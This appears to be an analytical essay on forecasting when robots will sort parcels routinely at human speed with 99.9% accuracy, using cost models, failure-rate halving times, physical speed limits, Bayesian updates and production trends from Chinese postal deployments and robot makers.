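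Employment figures are published regularly, and companies can't edit them to look better, as they can with videos. But the figures also depend on the volume of goods to be moved, so a forecaster could be right about the robots and still get this question wrong. For example, if robots cut the labour needed per parcel by 10% while the number of parcels grows by 15%, employment rises by 3.5%.

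## How to forecast physical work from these curves

In 2016 survey respondents had to guess when robots would acquire physical skills, because hardly anyone had measured robots doing the work. For some jobs those measurements now exist, so a forecaster can start from them:

1. Choose the quantity the buyer pays for.
2. Find repeated measurements of it on the same job, preferably at a working site.
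3. Plot the failure rate on a logarithmic scale and work out how long it takes to halve.
4. Look for physical limits on speed and reliability.
5. Check that the robot reaches the required speed and success rate in the same run.
6. Add time for pilots, safety approval and installation.
7. Vary each input to see which moves the date most.

Parcel sorting is a good task for trying this method because robots already do it in Chinese postal centres. The robot picks up a small parcel, turns it so that a scanner can read the label, and puts it on the sorting line. The forecast is for the date when robots will do this as routine paid work, at human speed and with 99.9% success.

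### The cost of a correct parcel

A postal operator pays for parcels that go to the right place. Each one costs

cost per correct unit = (*R* + *H*) / *T*,

where *R* is the robot's cost per hour, *H* is the cost of human help per hour and *T* is the number of correct units per hour.

Suppose the robot costs $17 an hour, about Agility's planned rent spread over 20-hour days, and attempts 1,500 parcels an hour. A worker paid $25 an hour spends 20 seconds putting each failed parcel back in the queue. In the last column, one failure in ten instead goes unnoticed and costs $5 to fix.

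| Success rate | Failures per hour | Cost per correct parcel | Cost if some failures go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 2.80 cents | 8.20 cents |
| 95% | 75 | 1.92 cents | 4.48 cents |
| 99% | 15 | 1.29 cents | 1.78 cents |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 1.15 cents | 1.20 cents |

A person on the same wage who sorts 1,290 parcels an hour costs 1.94 cents a parcel. If staff catch every failure, the robot breaks even at a success rate of about 95%, and going from 99% to 99.9% saves very little. If some parcels travel to the wrong city first, the robot needs a success rate close to 99% to compete.

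Postal operators have started using sorting robots without waiting for 99.9% accuracy. By August 2026 a Shenzhen start-up had placed more than 200 in Guangdong's postal system, with an accuracy above 95%, according to 龙华新闻's *热浪中的快递分拣新工友* (2026). The robots move parcels with blurred labels or odd shapes to a separate area, which should prevent some of the expensive mistakes. A forecast of when robots will reach 99.9% therefore shouldn't be used to predict when they will first be worth buying.

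### Speed at the postal centres

Robots at a Shenzhen logistics centre at first sorted just over 100 parcels an hour, made many mistakes and needed staff beside them, according to 央视财经's *闯关升级！迈入工作一线，人形机器人成“明星员工”* (2026). The team recorded more examples of people handling parcels and tilted the sorting table so that the robots had to bend and turn less. After six months, the robots sorted 900 parcels an hour, or 85% of a worker's rate.

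Robotera's robots sorted 1,200 parcels an hour in the laboratory but only 800–900 when they first moved to real sorting lines, according to 钛媒体's *星动纪元自研具身分拣机器人落地十余个物流中心，分拣峰值达1500件/小时*. After more training on data from experienced sorters, the robots reached a peak of 1,500 an hour.

Peak and average rates are easy to confuse. In August 2026 the robots at China Post's Guangzhou centre sorted 600–700 parcels an hour, or 800 after long tuning, and reached 1,200 only at peak times, according to 南方都市报's *机器人每小时分拣近千件，广东邮政快递迈向无人化智能化转型* (2026).

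钛媒体 reported 1,500 as a peak. Six days later, in November, 光明网's *国内最大规模物流具身智能应用落地广东邮区网络* (2026) reported more than 1,500 as the average in normal operation. If the typical rate was still half to two-thirds of the peak, as in August, the robots' actual average was 750–1,000.

"Human speed" also needs a definition. The Shenzhen figures imply that a worker sorts about 1,060 parcels an hour, while 光明网 says a skilled sorter handles 1,500, the same as the robots. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, treats three seconds a parcel, or 1,200 an hour, as human parity, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*. Figure's intern averaged 1,290 an hour over a long shift, which makes that rate a reasonable standard.

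By this standard, the Chinese robots either already match human speed or need to become 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. If their speed doubles in a year, they would close any remaining gap within about nine months.

### From 5% failures to 0.1%

Failures are much harder to track. Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that the robots' speed rose from 1,200 to more than 1,500 parcels an hour after testing began in September, but gives no error rate. Analysts cited in 中财网's *星动纪元45台机器人落地杭州邮区 物流商业化迈出关键一步* (2026) recommend tracking the cost per operation, the share of parcels sorted wrongly and how often people intervene.

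Percentages hide progress near the top of the scale. Epoch AI, writing about AI benchmarks, explains that scores follow an S-curve because they can't go above 100%, so a good model and a much better one may look almost the same. Going from 95% to 99.9% success adds only five percentage points, but it cuts failures 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a failure rate that halves at regular intervals forms a straight line, and the time needed is

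*t* = *h* × log₂(*q*₀ / *q*₁),

where *h* is the halving time, *q*₀ is the starting failure rate and *q*₁ is the target. From 5% to 0.1% takes log₂(50), or about 5.6 halvings. That is 2.8 years if failures halve every six months and 5.6 years if they halve every twelve.

**Both halving times are assumptions.** There appears to be no published series that follows parcel-sorting failures at one working site for long enough to measure the halving time. The nearest measured series give very different answers:

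| Series | Halving time | Time from 5% to 0.1% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's robots on simple tasks, from 36% failures to 1% in five months | About 1 month | Under 6 months |
| Figure's robots turning parcel labels towards a scanner, from about 30% to 5% in three months | About 5 weeks | Under 7 months |
| Tesla's self-driving software | About 20 months | 9.4 years |

The Tesla figure comes from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measured progress in self-driving by the average time between failures. Driving is a very different task, but the figure is based on real roads. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, partly because developers can run and score them cheaply.

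Figure AI's parcel series is the closest match to the job. *Scaling Helix* attributes the gains to more demonstrations, a memory of recent camera images, and force sensing. In a separate comparison, failures fell from 11.8% to 5.6% when the company trained the same model on 60 hours of demonstrations instead of 10. If that relationship continued, reaching a 0.1% failure rate would take about 16,000 times the 60 hours, or nearly a million hours.

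Two hundred robots working 21 hours a day would record a million hours in about eight months. But most of those recordings would show ordinary parcels, and the remaining failures probably come from unusual ones. Extending a curve from a sixfold increase in data to a 16,000-fold one is also risky.

Some robots are already close to the target on easier work, such as packing blocks, which don't crumple or arrive with torn labels. Generalist reports that its robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention, which puts the failure rate below about 0.17% at 95% confidence.

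A reliable estimate of halving time also requires enough failures. Suppose a site counts 25 failures in 500 parcels and, a year later, 25 in 1,000. The failure rate has halved in twelve months, but with so few failures the true halving time could be from about seven months to five years. Counting 400 failures each time would narrow the range to about 10–15 months. A robot that handles 1,500 parcels an hour and fails on 5% of them would produce 400 failures in under six hours.

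### Physical limits

If 0.2% of parcels arrive with unreadable labels, no robot can put 99.9% of all parcels on the line correctly. A robot can reach 99.9% only if setting aside a parcel with an unreadable label counts as a success, and the forecaster has to decide in advance whether it does.

Speed has a limit as well. Suppose an arm moves each parcel 60 cm and can't accelerate faster than 10 metres per second squared without losing its grip. Speeding up for half the distance and braking for the other half takes

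2 × √(0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.5 seconds.

The return journey takes just as long. If gripping, turning and releasing the parcel takes another second, one arm could sort about 1,800 parcels an hour. A second arm could raise the limit, but the ninefold gain in Shenzhen can't happen again on the same line. The Guangzhou centre's target is 1,600 an hour by the second quarter of 2027.

A robot may also have to give up accuracy for speed. When Figure enlarged its model, the average time per parcel fell from 4.31 to 4.05 seconds, but the company describes accuracy at the faster setting only as "above 92%", compared with 94.4% before. If working at human speed doubled the failure rate, the robot would have to halve its failure rate one more time to reach the target.

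### A date for the parcel robot

The remaining input is the time between the first robots that meet the standard and routine use. Driving and warehouse picking took more than a decade to go from contest to production, but parcel robots have already made much of that transition. The Guangzhou pilot began in March 2026, and by November the robots were working at 11 sites in eight cities. The Shenzhen start-up expects to set up each new site in about 15 days, and its robots work behind railings, which should simplify safety approval.

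Even so, an operator would probably want the robots to get through a peak shopping season before relying on them. Half a year is a plausible minimum if the improved software runs on robots already in place. Three years would allow for new equipment, a slow safety review or a postponed budget.

The central case below starts with a 5% failure rate in December 2026, halves it every nine months and adds a one-year deployment lag, which gives a date in early 2032. Each row changes one input.

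| Input | Earlier case | Later case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time: 6 or 12 months | Autumn 2030 | Summer 2033 | 2.8 years |
| Starting failure rate: 1% or 10% | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 | 2.5 years |
| Deployment lag: 6 months or 3 years | Late summer 2031 | Early 2034 | 2.5 years |
| Effect of human speed on failures: none or doubled | Early 2032 | Late 2032 | 9 months |

The date depends most on the halving time, and the table probably understates how much. The date would be mid-2028 with Figure's halving time of five weeks and 2037 with Tesla's of 20 months.

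The starting failure rate matters nearly as much. TechRadar's reporter watched part of an eight-hour Figure livestream and noticed only a couple of mistakes. A 5% failure rate would have meant about one a minute, so Figure's robots may already be well below 5%.

The date is spring 2030 if the halving time and lag both take their short values, and summer 2035 if both take their long values. The rapid improvement in robot control in late 2026 favours the earlier half of this range. A reasonable forecast might be a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 85% by the end of 2035. Relaxing the target to 99% would bring the central case forward by two and a half years, to 2029.

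### How much a race record should change

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast world, where handling failures halve every six months, and a 70% chance to a slow one, where they halve every twelve. Then a humanoid breaks a sprint record. The forecaster thinks this was 90% likely in the fast world and 70% likely in the slow one, since stronger joints and better simulation make robots run faster even if their hands don't improve. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the fast world becomes

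(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.

The expected time to reach 0.1% failures falls from 4.8 years to 4.6, so the record brings the date forward by about two months. Other inputs give different results:

| Belief in the fast world before the record | Chance of the record if fast | Chance of the record if slow | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
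| 30% | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |

Running records justify a large change to a forecast only if robots would rarely break them without handling also improving fast. That is hard to defend, because training in simulation works much better for running than for handling.

Counting related records separately is another way to overreact. If the same robot design wins the 400 metres a few days after the 100 metres, the second result adds very little evidence, but applying the same update again would raise the belief to about 42%.

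A day of parcel sorting would be far more informative. After a year, the failure rate would have fallen from 5% to 1.25% in the fast world and to 2.5% in the slow one. A test of 10,000 parcels, which would take one robot less than seven hours, would produce about 125 failures in the fast world and about 250 in the slow one, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

### Robots built and work done

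Production curves instead show how many robots factories could supply if buyers wanted them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. It extends that trend to about 75 million in 2031. Doubling the rounded 2025 figure twelve times gives 66 million, so the published estimate presumably uses a slightly faster rate.

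Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation naive. It assumes that production will keep doubling every six months for six years, and that there will be enough buyers, factories and parts to support that growth. They consider the recent trend "anomalous" because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. A doubling time of nine months gives about 4 million for 2031, and twelve months gives about 1 million. The trend requires a fourfold rise in 2026, but Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 shipments that year is roughly three times the 2025 estimate, if the two counts are comparable. Growth at that slower rate every year would give about 15 million in 2031.

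Parts are another limit. Reducers are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Building 75 million humanoids would take 150 times as many reducers. Suppliers can expand, but new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

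Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could make a year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think 1.5–3 million is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates assume that people still run the expansion, so robots that build robots, or much more capable AI, could make it faster.

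How much work robots do depends on how many are deployed, how long they run and how fast they work, as well as how many are built. Suppose manufacturers build a million humanoids and 30% go to real-world jobs, the share IDC estimated for early 2026. If each of those 300,000 robots works 12 hours a day at half a person's speed, it does six human hours of work, or three-quarters of an eight-hour shift. Together they do about 225,000 full-time shifts of work a day.

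Robot production is unlikely to be the main constraint on parcel sorting. China handled nearly 200 billion parcels in 2025. A robot sorting 1,500 an hour for 21 hours a day would handle about 11.5 million a year, so about 17,000 robots could handle every parcel once. If each parcel needed handling three times, China would need about 52,000 robots, close to Counterpoint's forecast for humanoid shipments in 2026. At half that speed it would need twice as many, and busy seasons would require spare robots, but manufacturers could still build them within a few years.

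### Trends or first principles

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compares two ways to forecast AI, extending past progress and reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. The second uses evidence such as the computing power of the human brain, the available training data and the cost of scoring attempts. Erdil thinks trends are often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, and that first principles work much better for tasks it can't do or does very poorly.

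The best argument for forecasting from trends is that they reflect difficulties nobody has thought of. A record of parcel failures includes the effects of torn labels, worn grippers and tired attendants, whether or not the forecaster knows about them. Trends in AI have also been fairly steady. METR compared progress in areas from mathematics to self-driving and found that it was exponential or faster in all of them, though at very different rates.

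But a trend can't include an ability that doesn't exist yet. Erdil points to a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming or mathematics. Erdil also warns that benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, so drawing a straight line through very low robotics scores could wrongly suggest that success is decades or even centuries away.

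Reasoning from first principles can alert forecasters to such jumps. The human brain can control a skilled pair of hands, so a computer of roughly its power could too, given the right algorithm. A forecaster can ask what is missing, and whether developers can simulate the task and score it automatically. Those questions would have helped the 2016 survey's respondents, who expected robots to fold laundry before they could outrun people.

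This method can show that a task is possible without showing when robots will be able to do it. A robot with as much computing power as a brain may still lack a durable hand. The same kind of reasoning also led Brooks to argue that robots need touch for skilled handling, but robots later turned keys using only cameras.

Parcel sorting can now be forecast from trends, because robots do it every day and the main problem is missing data. House wiring still has to be forecast from first principles. For jobs in between, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) suggests a compromise: choose real tasks, test AI on them regularly and write down dated probabilities. It does this for three office tasks. A warehouse manager could do the same by testing new robots on the same crate of awkward parcels every few months.

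The author also warns against treating one task as a whole job, because the bottleneck moves once AI can do that task. Even if a robot feeds parcels perfectly, people still have to clear jams, repair torn packaging and maintain the machines.

### What to watch for

The table applies the same update to events that could happen by the end of 2027, starting from a 30% probability of the fast world. The probabilities are rough judgements that a forecaster should replace as better evidence appears.

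| Observation | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postal site reports under 1.5% failures for a month at human speed | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| One attendant looks after 20 robots on a normal shift | 50% | 20% | 52% |
| Guangzhou's robots average 1,600 parcels an hour by mid-2027 | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| A humanoid sets another sprint record | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| A large postal customer sends its robots back | 10% | 20% | 18% |
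| Failures at working sites are still around 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |

The Guangzhou target has little effect on the forecast because it concerns speed, which is already close to the human standard. A returned fleet is weaker evidence than it looks, since the customer may have returned it for commercial reasons. The failure rates deserve the most weight, provided the site counts every parcel, including those a person had to rescue.
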